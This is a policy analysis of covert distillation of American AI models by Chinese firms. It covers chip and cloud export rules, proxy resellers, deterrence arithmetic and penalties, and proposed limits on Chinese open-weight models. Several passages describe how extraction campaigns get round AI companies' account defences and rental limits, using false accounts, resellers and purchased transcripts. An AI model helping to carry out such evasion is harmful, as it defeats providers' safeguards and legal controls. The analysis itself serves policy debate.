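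Fedasiuk's definition is close to Maldonado's, even though Fedasiuk wants tougher action and Maldonado wants a more careful bill. A law that required both deception and scale would exclude the Paris start-up and the researcher in Toronto. It would cover the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, if the government could confirm who was behind the accounts. It would not cover an operator that bought its transcripts, but Congress could close part of that gap by also penalizing anyone who knowingly buys, in bulk, answers that someone else obtained by fraud.

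## Could limits on chips, cloud computing and resold access reduce extraction?

Chip limits do little to stop an operator from collecting a model's answers, because that takes very little computing power. They can slow the training that follows, and insiders at two Chinese companies expect the newest limits to delay their next models. Action against proxy resellers would disrupt collection more directly, but resellers are easy to replace and also serve many people who are not copying anything.

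### Does copying replace chips or require them?

In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that distillation undermines export controls, because a developer that can't get enough advanced chips can copy abilities instead of developing them. It also argued that large-scale extraction requires advanced chips, so restricting them would limit extraction too. These arguments can be compatible, since copying may reduce the number of chips a developer needs without reducing it to zero. Both suit Anthropic, which competes with the companies concerned.

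Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the necessary compute severalfold, which supports the claim that distillation weakens the controls. If the controls leave a company with a third of the chips it wants, and distillation lets it manage with a third, the controls are much less effective.

The claim that extraction needs chips is only partly right. Claude's answers come from chips that Anthropic owns or rents, and an operator needs only ordinary servers to send the requests and save the replies. Training on the replies takes more. As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* active parameters on *D* tokens takes about this many arithmetic operations:

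$$C\approx 6ND$$

Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on the 80 billion extracted tokens in the earlier example would take about 1.8 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might use 40% of that in practice. On those assumptions, 750 H100s would finish the training in about 16 hours, but would need about four months to pretrain the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

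The reinforcement learning that follows needs far more chips, since a single attempt at a programming task can run to tens of thousands of tokens. If a developer used as much computing power for this stage as for pretraining, the 750 chips would be busy for another four months. Kimi K3 also has about four times as many total parameters as V3. So a chip shortage limits how far a company can improve on what it copied, but barely limits how much it can copy.

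Copying has evidently not freed Moonshot from needing chips. US allegations over K3 include access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware as well as extraction (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). The technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Within two weeks of K3's launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a significantly larger successor (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

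### The chip rules in December 2026

American rules treat buying a chip and renting it differently.

| Route to American chips | Position for Chinese companies |
|---|---|
| Buying chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X | the Commerce Department decides case by case, under strict conditions |
| Buying stronger chips, such as Nvidia's B200 | Commerce presumes refusal |
| Renting more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing abroad | the supplier or data centre needs a licence, which Commerce decides case by case |
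| Renting less than that abroad | the November rule requires no licence for the rental |

The Commerce Department relaxed its policy on H200-class chips in January. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips also travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

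Few H200s reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), though The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Beijing was also rationing imports. It let the first deliveries go to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter.

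Until last month, a Chinese company could legally rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not have bought. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided that export rules did not cover cloud computing.

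The bureau largely closed that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Cornelißen converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. A customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and therefore part of Alibaba's and ByteDance's business.

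The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence if they file reports, which gives them an advantage over local cloud companies.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are "linked", meaning networked to work as a unit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises owners of several sites to check whether their sites would count together and to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing. A developer could try to rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for pretraining, which requires chips to exchange data constantly, but separate sites can more easily share the work of generating attempts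 for reinforcement learning. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January and could say in the final rule whether such an arrangement counts as linked. The initial training on copied answers takes 16 hours on 750 chips, which fits under the limit either way.

### What insiders told Reuters

On 26 November Reuters published the fullest account so far of how the chip limits and the AI companies' new defences are affecting Chinese developers. It relied on anonymous sources familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot.

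Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person cited in The Business Times blamed the delay partly on stronger safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot is more exposed because it trains its models on computing rented abroad. It usually puts out a major release about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company had begun asking European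 cloud companies before the rule appeared, mainly about capacity to run its models but also about training clusters.

A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had also slowed the company's work. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, because their latest releases are attractive substitutes (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

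If the source is reliable, this is the closest thing yet to an admission that Moonshot depends on distilling American models. It fits the accusations against the company, which have grown since February. According to Constantin, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in September, up from 3.4 million in its first disclosure. The source's account is also evidence against the sceptics' prediction that a cut-off would hardly hamper Chinese developers, although Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro after the defences tightened.

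However, staff at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington, and a model of 3 trillion parameters can be delayed for many reasons. The chip rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, since Commerce announced the rule only on the 16th. Moonshot's estimate of 12 months is a worst case, because the rule doesn't restrict smaller rentals and lets Commerce license larger ones. The move to Google's and Meta's models also suggests that good defences at two companies partly divert extraction to others. Whether this distillation is covert depends on how Moonshot gets the answers.

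### Making suppliers check their customers

Data centres can check their largest customers fairly easily. An hour on Nvidia's B300, a slightly newer chip than the B200, cost $7.19 in late November, according to a price index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, 330 chips would cost about $21 million a year. Few customers spend that much, so it is reasonable to ask those that do for proof of who owns them. The November rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, but deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under American export law.

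Some proposals go further. In January 2024, Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who train certain powerful models. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Two years later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Act would let Commerce control remote use of a chip whether or not the chip had been exported. It does not appear to have become law either.

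These measures apply to people who rent chips. Someone who buys answers from Claude doesn't rent chips, so Congress would need a separate rule to make AI companies verify their customers. That rule could require the companies to identify the owners of business accounts and to impose the same duty on every cloud platform or aggregator that resells their models.

Deciding which accounts should face identity checks would be hard. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, the accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would each have spent less than $100 in six weeks. A rule that applied only to large customers would miss them all, while a rule broad enough to cover them would also require identity documents from ordinary subscribers. Even then, a reseller could pay people to open accounts in their own names. Identity checks would help most if companies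 used them to find accounts with the same owner or payment method.

### Which law reaches a reseller?

The September advisory's name for proxy resellers, "transfer stations", translates the Chinese term many of them advertise under. Their customers are largely in China, but where the businesses are located is much less clear, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a list of them. A reseller can hold its accounts, payment cards and servers in several countries, and has good reason to keep them all outside China, because an account that looked Chinese would soon be closed.

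A reseller in the United States that lies to get its accounts risks a lawsuit for breach of contract and prosecution for fraud. It therefore has reason to operate from abroad, though it may still need helpers in the country. If it operates from a country such as Singapore, the United States can ask the local police for help, or seek extradition if the conduct is also a crime there. American sanctions could also cut the reseller off from dollar payments.

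American courts have little power over resellers in China, but Beijing has its own grounds to act against them. Chinese rules generally require a company to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, and Claude and GPT are not registered there. Without conceding anything about distillation, Beijing could therefore close resellers that openly advertise these models. This would be a modest request for American officials to make, and it would help test whether Chinese officials are as willing to act against intellectual-property theft as they said in Chengdu.

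H.R. 8283 and Just Security's plan both single out resellers, which is fair because resellers' business depends on deceiving the AI company. But a new reseller needs little more than accounts, payment cards and a website, so closing resellers one at a time would probably raise the price of resold access more than it reduced the supply.

If the resellers disappeared, their honest customers in China would lose the best American models, and most would presumably switch to Kimi, GLM or Qwen, giving the accused companies more customers. People in other countries that American companies don't serve would lose access too. Both groups would at least avoid the risks of using a reseller, which can read everything its customers send, sell the transcripts, or pass off a cheaper model as Claude.

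American companies could reduce this harm by selling individuals in China verified accounts with low usage limits. This would also remove some of the honest traffic that helps conceal extraction. But resellers would try to buy up those accounts too, and Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons.

### Smugglers, Chinese chips and lost sales

Smuggling could undo much of what the rules achieve. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American scrutiny, bought Nvidia chips in deals worth $12 billion, and that some may have gone to China. That sum would probably buy well over 100,000 chips. If even a small fraction reached Chinese developers, it would outweigh many refused rentals. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and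 tighter chip licensing, so their governments now have more reason to investigate. The bureau has not shown that it can check thousands of buildings itself.

Chinese companies can also use Chinese chips. Constantin reports that Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, has partly switched on a data centre that uses them. Chinese chipmakers gain whenever Washington or Beijing limits imports, and James thinks they had already taken the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. But if the insider is right that the overseas rule could delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's own data centre can't yet meet its needs.

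Nvidia bears the most obvious cost, and has left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, its chief executive until last month, argued in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. He was defending his company's sales, but less revenue also means less money for American chip research. Data-centre operators in Asia stand to lose Chinese tenants and are already approaching American clients to replace them. If those clients take the space, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could end up with more computing power as well as weaker rivals.

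Critics of the controls also say that scarcity leads Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If that is true, a future limit on chips will have less effect. But developers with more chips can also benefit from the design, especially if Z.ai publishes it. Efficiency has not reduced demand for chips so far. After K3 revived doubts about heavy American spending, analysts still expected demand for computing to keep rising (Liu, 2026, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*).

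Copying is one of those efficient methods. The fewer chips a company has, the more it gains from copying a model that another company has already paid to train, so tighter chip limits may lead to more attempts at extraction. Washington therefore has a reason to press AI companies, including those whose models Moonshot is now said to be distilling, on their defences while it restricts chips.

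## Would penalties change the operators' behaviour?

Penalties could probably change what Alibaba and MiniMax do, because both have a lot of business outside China to lose. Penalties would have less effect on DeepSeek, which sells little abroad, and on Z.ai, which is already on the Entity List for other reasons. So far none of the six accused companies has had much reason to stop. American officials have threatened sanctions since July but do not appear to have imposed any over distillation.

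### When does extraction pay?

There are two ways to deter someone. Deterrence by denial makes the act harder or less rewarding, as a lock does for a burglar. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens a cost afterwards, as a prison sentence does. An operator that weighs its interests coolly will extract when

$$G > C + pL$$

where *G* is what the answers are worth to it, *C* is the cost of getting them, *p* is the chance of a penalty for extraction, and *L* is the loss that the penalty would cause.

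Suppose a campaign is worth $50 million to an operator and access costs $2 million. The access cost is slightly above the earlier estimate for 80 billion tokens, to allow for the false accounts. A penalty would cost the operator $200 million, but the operator puts the chance of a penalty at 5%, so the expected penalty is only $10 million. That leaves an expected gain of $38 million. The campaign would be unprofitable only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 24%. The table gives several variations on these invented figures.

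| Situation | Gain | Access cost | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50m | $2m | 5% of $200m = $10m | +$38m |
| Better defences at AI companies | $10m | $6m | $10m | −$6m |
| Investigations make a penalty likelier | $50m | $2m | 30% of $200m = $60m | −$12m |
| Harsher sanctions | $50m | $2m | 5% of $1bn = $50m | −$2m |
| Operator with little left to lose | $50m | $2m | 5% of $20m = $1m | +$47m |

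Hiding a model's reasoning lowers *G*, while closing accounts and pursuing resellers raise *C*. The investigation and public list in H.R. 8283 would raise *p*, and blocking sanctions would raise *L*. Chip limits could raise or lower *G*, because an operator with fewer chips can make less use of the answers but has more need of a shortcut.

A penalty deters extraction only if the operator can avoid it by not extracting. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). November's limits on renting chips abroad also apply whether or not a company has opened a false account. These measures may be justified on other grounds, but they give a company no reason to stop extracting if it expects to face them anyway.

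Under the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but research on crime suggests that the chance matters more. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much better evidence for deterrence from the certainty of being caught than from longer sentences. Companies with lawyers may weigh risks more carefully than individual criminals do, but they too will discount a threat that nobody has carried out. Just Security describes the operators as currently facing a high expected benefit and a "near-zero expected cost". In the spring, Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would deter Chinese laboratories.

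Their doubts look justified. Alibaba's alleged campaign began after Anthropic's first public accusations, and Anthropic's count for Moonshot rose about sevenfold between February and September. Better detection may account for some of the rise, but publicity evidently did not end the practice. Denying access seems to have done more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the companies' sudden difficulties to American AI companies' defences and the government's chip rule, neither of which is a punishment for extraction.

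### Who has the most to lose?

| Operator | What it has at risk outside China | Penalty likely to hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York shares, foreign shops, cloud business | blocking sanctions |
| MiniMax | most of its customers, app-store access | blocking sanctions |
| Moonshot | rented computing | a ban on cloud suppliers |
| Z.ai | foreign investors and customers | investment ban or blocking sanctions |
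| DeepSeek | supply of American chips | stricter chip enforcement |
| StepFun | apparently little | unclear |

Alibaba is the most exposed in absolute terms. Its shares trade in New York, it has cloud data centres in the United States, and its international shopping businesses brought in about 13% of its revenue in the year to March 2025. It has also shown that it cares about American designations: it sued after the Pentagon put it on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. In October a federal judge in California blocked part of the lobbying restrictions that come with the listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026). Alibaba has promised to fight the Apex listing too, as Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

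MiniMax is much smaller but depends more on foreign revenue. More than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, according to the prospectus for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong. Much of that comes from apps that people download through Apple and Google and pay for by card. If the US imposed blocking sanctions, American app stores and payment companies would have to drop MiniMax, which could destroy most of its business within weeks.

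Anthropic nonetheless accuses these two companies of some of the largest campaigns. If it is right, having a lot to lose did not deter them, presumably because they thought a penalty unlikely. Alibaba had some reason to think so, because a President would hesitate to impose full sanctions, which would also hurt its American shareholders and the merchants who buy through its sites. A threat to sanction MiniMax is more credible, since Americans would lose far less.

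Moonshot depends on computing rented abroad, so Washington has a good threat in cutting off that access, but the November rule has already carried out part of it. Washington might now achieve more by offering to license Moonshot's rentals if it stopped using false accounts than by making a further threat.

DeepSeek publishes its models and earns little from foreign customers, so its main weakness is its need for chips. Just Security cites a senior American official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If that is true, an Entity List entry would ban chips that DeepSeek already obtains illegally, but it would also end any chance of the company buying H200s with a licence. StepFun is best known for supplying Chinese phone and car makers, and there is little public evidence that it has much to lose in the United States.

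### Did the Entity List fail to deter Z.ai?

Only one of the six, Z.ai, was under a major American penalty while it was allegedly extracting. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, and nine related firms on the Entity List on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Zhipu objected that its addition to the US Entity List had no factual basis. It also said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Impact*. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and foreign partnerships. Zhipu had an obvious motive to reassure its customers, but the listing did not keep investors away. The company sold shares in Hong Kong a year later, which the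 Entity List does not forbid.

If the September advisory is right that Z.ai extracted answers from GPT and Claude after being placed on the Entity List, the listing neither prevented nor deterred the extraction. This is unsurprising, because the list restricts what Americans may supply, and a reseller with false accounts ignores those restrictions.

But the case is weak evidence about whether a penalty *for extraction* would work. Commerce's published reason for the listing was military modernisation, with no mention of distillation, so Z.ai had no cause to think that leaving Claude alone would get it off the list. By then it also had less to lose, so its position was close to the one in the last row of the first table. The listing may even have made extraction more attractive by making chips harder to get.

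Nobody knows how much Z.ai would have extracted if it had not been put on the Entity List, and the agencies accuse five companies that were not on the list of doing the same thing. The accusation also rests on an advisory with several demonstrable mistakes. Z.ai's record is a good reason not to expect much from an Entity List entry with no conditions attached, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

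### What happened after the 2015 hacking accord?

The United States has tried before to stop Chinese organisations from stealing commercial secrets by hacking. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies in the nuclear, steel and solar industries, but none has stood trial. In April 2015, President Obama signed the executive order that allows sanctions for cyber-enabled theft. That summer, newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies just before a state visit by Xi Jinping. During the visit, in September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal intellectual property for its own companies.

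In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that network break-ins it attributed to Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun by mid-2014, before the accord, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the army and the public exposure of the hackers. The improvement did not last. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the accord, and prosecutors charged two more hackers, this time a pair linked to the Ministry of State Security.

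Even a year or two of restraint would be valuable in AI because models become obsolete quickly. The accord is also evidence that a believable threat can work without being carried out, since Obama got a promise in return for holding back the sanctions on companies.

The 2015 agreement would be harder to repeat for distillation. The officers charged in 2014 worked for the Chinese state, so Xi could order them to stop. No public evidence shows that the state directs the extraction campaigns, although it could certainly tell the companies to end them. Beijing also accepted in 2015 that stealing secrets by hacking was wrong, but it regards distillation as normal. It could keep that position if it promised only to stop the use of false accounts and resellers. The two governments have already agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on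 Chinese AI firms* (2026), so they would not need a new forum to negotiate such a promise.

### What did the listing of Huawei achieve?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shows that an export penalty can badly damage a company but may do little to change its behaviour. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, after prosecutors had charged it with evading sanctions on Iran. Its revenue kept growing at first, because temporary licences and chips made outside the United States reduced the effect. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to foreign chips made with American technology, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% the next year.

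By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 peak, and the company was selling phones with advanced chips made in China. Huawei had lost several years and much of its foreign phone business because of the listing. But the Commerce Department never set out what Huawei could do to get off the list, so the company put its effort into doing without American suppliers.

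The outcome was different for ZTE, a smaller rival. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it because it had broken an earlier settlement over Iran, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the American government. The ban worked because ZTE could not survive without American parts and Washington told it how to get the ban lifted. But it is an awkward example of success, because President Trump had offered ZTE a way out after Xi asked him to.

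Computing power would be the operators' equivalent of the parts ZTE lost. A company like Moonshot might accept inspections to regain access to it. If the company sees no way to regain access, it has strong reason to switch to Chinese chips as fast as it can, as Huawei did.

### Secret evidence and hidden buyers

To be deterred, an operator also has to believe that Washington can catch it. The government's best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, and publishing it could expose the source. But the government can impose some penalties without publishing that evidence. Commerce gave a one-sentence public reason for listing Zhipu, and a committee can rely on classified files. The 2014 indictment gave names, dates and methods in great detail, and the government apparently did not regret it. In an extraction case, logs from Anthropic and OpenAI could supply much of the proof.

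Keeping the evidence secret does more harm after a penalty than before it. A company that does not know which conduct led to its penalty can't tell what to stop, and one penalised by mistake can't correct the error. Other governments are also less likely to act on evidence they have not seen.

Intermediaries are a harder problem. If the government penalises companies that open false accounts, an operator can have a reseller open them or buy finished transcripts from a data supplier. The operator pays a little more for access but is much less likely to be caught. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole but concluded that the government should keep using it.

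A recent case suggests a better approach. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected with Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report. They included his start-up, Zhisuan, and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for shares. The department said Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from significant trade secret theft, which is the test in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. A rule that covers those who knowingly benefit would make it riskier to buy extracted answers from someone else.

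The case also shows the limits of that approach. It concerned internal files rather than a model's answers, and the sanctions came more than two years after prosecutors first charged Ding. The criminal case has since weakened. The jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage, but a judge dismissed those charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing.

### Penalties as bargaining chips

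Trade talks have probably made American threats less convincing than any lack of evidence has. By June 2026, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. A Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail reports that at least 75 Chinese entities in chipmaking and AI had gone through the committee and were waiting to be listed. According to its sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Commerce had considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025.

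An operator that read these reports would sensibly lower its estimate of *p*. The companies know that each round of talks gives the administration another reason to wait.

Trading away a penalty isn't always a mistake. Obama did so in 2015 in return for a promise about the conduct he was complaining of. But if Washington gives up sanctions over extraction in return for soybean purchases or mineral exports, it teaches operators that someone else will bear the consequences of their actions. The October sanctions and the November listing of Apex suggest that the administration has become more willing to act, but neither concerned distillation.

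### How might China retaliate?

China's commerce ministry has threatened retaliation several times. On 27 July it promised "all necessary measures" if Washington investigated and sanctioned Chinese AI companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). On 9 September it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress the companies, but in the same statement it offered constructive talks.

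On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

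No published source appears to establish that the draft is the countermeasure promised five weeks earlier. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. When it condemned the American sanctions four days later, it did not mention the draft, at least in Xinhua's account. Officials had probably begun work on a list of 23 technologies before September. Beijing could still use the controls to retaliate, because a licensing system lets it refuse American customers whenever it likes.

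China would achieve almost nothing by punishing American AI companies, because they sell so little there, but it could hurt the United States more in other ways. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious threat, since China has used them before and the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing can also act against individual companies. Xiong (2026) reports in *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* that in June it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American firms with military links, citing national security.

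The response to the October sanctions was much milder. The ministry called them malicious and again promised to take "all necessary measures", but on 9 November it extended the suspension of its trade and investment ban on 11 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). It also extended the suspension of export controls on 16 others (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Beijing was evidently willing to overlook penalties on five minor companies, but it may not overlook penalties on Alibaba or DeepSeek. Because the extensions last only two months, it can reinstate the measures in January.

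This is another reason to start with a narrow penalty. Sanctions on a reseller, or on one company for documented fraud, would test Beijing's reaction at a modest economic cost. Full sanctions on all six operators at once could cost American manufacturers more than extraction costs Anthropic.

### Would allied governments join?

The United States would need its allies' help most in restricting access to computing power. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, and a European cloud company could replace an American one unless its own government objected. Washington could threaten to sanction such companies, as Just Security proposes for the last stage of its plan, but that would cause a quarrel with the governments whose help it needs.

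No allied government is known to have penalised an operator since the State Department's cable in April. The European Union can sanction foreigners for serious cyberattacks, and in 2020 it sanctioned two Chinese hackers and a company. But a paid request from a false account may not count as a cyberattack under its sanctions rules.

Allies also have less reason to care, because the main victims are American companies and many European businesses use the cheap Chinese models that came out of the disputed training. Washington gave allies further cause for doubt when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that British officials feared AI companies were going along with American protectionism, after Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model before release. The worry is reasonable,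 although *Global Times*, where Chen and Li write, has an interest in emphasising such disagreements. A government will be reluctant to risk Chinese retaliation to protect a model that its own citizens might lose access to.

Huawei is the most relevant precedent. Australia barred it from 5G networks in 2018, before the American listing. Britain decided in January 2020 to let it keep a limited role, then reversed itself in July, largely because new American chip rules had made Huawei's supplies unreliable. Germany took until 2024 to agree on removing its equipment from the core of the network. Allies acted, but slowly, and they will probably treat extraction the same way, so Washington should not choose a penalty that works only if everyone joins at the start.

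## What is the case for restricting Chinese open-weight models?

Supporters of restrictions have several serious reasons to worry about Chinese open-weight models, but only one depends on copying. Fedasiuk notes that people who want to keep the models out of American infrastructure cite both theft and security risks. Some of those risks come from a developer that answers to Beijing, and others come from publishing any powerful model's weights. The proposed measures range from limits on government purchases to a ban on importing any Chinese AI.

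### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which would let American companies run the model on their own servers.

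On 20 July, Axios reported signs that the Trump administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had not decided to, but K3 had revived ideas that they had dropped in 2025. One was an official warning about Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged companies from using their models. Another was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. Colleagues who feared slowing innovation had blocked all three, but some of those colleagues had since left. One source expected procurement rules and public pressure on companies instead of an outright ban.

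American AI companies would gain from a ban, and another source told Axios that every three to five months the leading laboratories or their allies proposed banning open-source models. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. That month, Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban on open weights.

The White House soon took a narrower position. Kratsios praised legitimate distillation and condemned the covert, industrial kind. This distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad limits on open weights, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August the administration settled on a voluntary framework for working with AI companies before they release powerful models, which explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Limits on using Chinese models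 were "still being negotiated separately", according to a person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American models. It has not yet listed any for that reason, and a listing would not stop Americans from using a company's models.

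### What people mean by a ban

| Measure | Who has proposed or considered it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use by federal agencies | sponsors of the No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill; Senator Tom Cotton | a 2025 law covers the Pentagon, and an October order covers civilian agencies |
| No use by government contractors | Cotton; the chairmen of two House committees | the 2025 law covers defence contractors |
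| No use in critical infrastructure | the House chairmen, for sensitive functions | a recommendation only |
| No commercial use | Commerce officials, whose 2025 draft rules might have gone this far | officials dropped the draft |
| No hosting or importing of weights | Senator Josh Hawley, for imports; White House officials, who considered conditions on hosting | Hawley's bill is not law, and officials dropped the hosting order |

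Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 already bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and bars its contractors from using them, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for scientific research and other purposes. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records that the section names DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer. The section also covers other companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence.

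Congress may soon revise that law. Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill for fiscal 2027, has the heading "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", which resembles the title of section 1532. The next section concerns an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI system that could reveal that a supplier's product contains a Chinese model. The Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June, but it does not appear to have become law.

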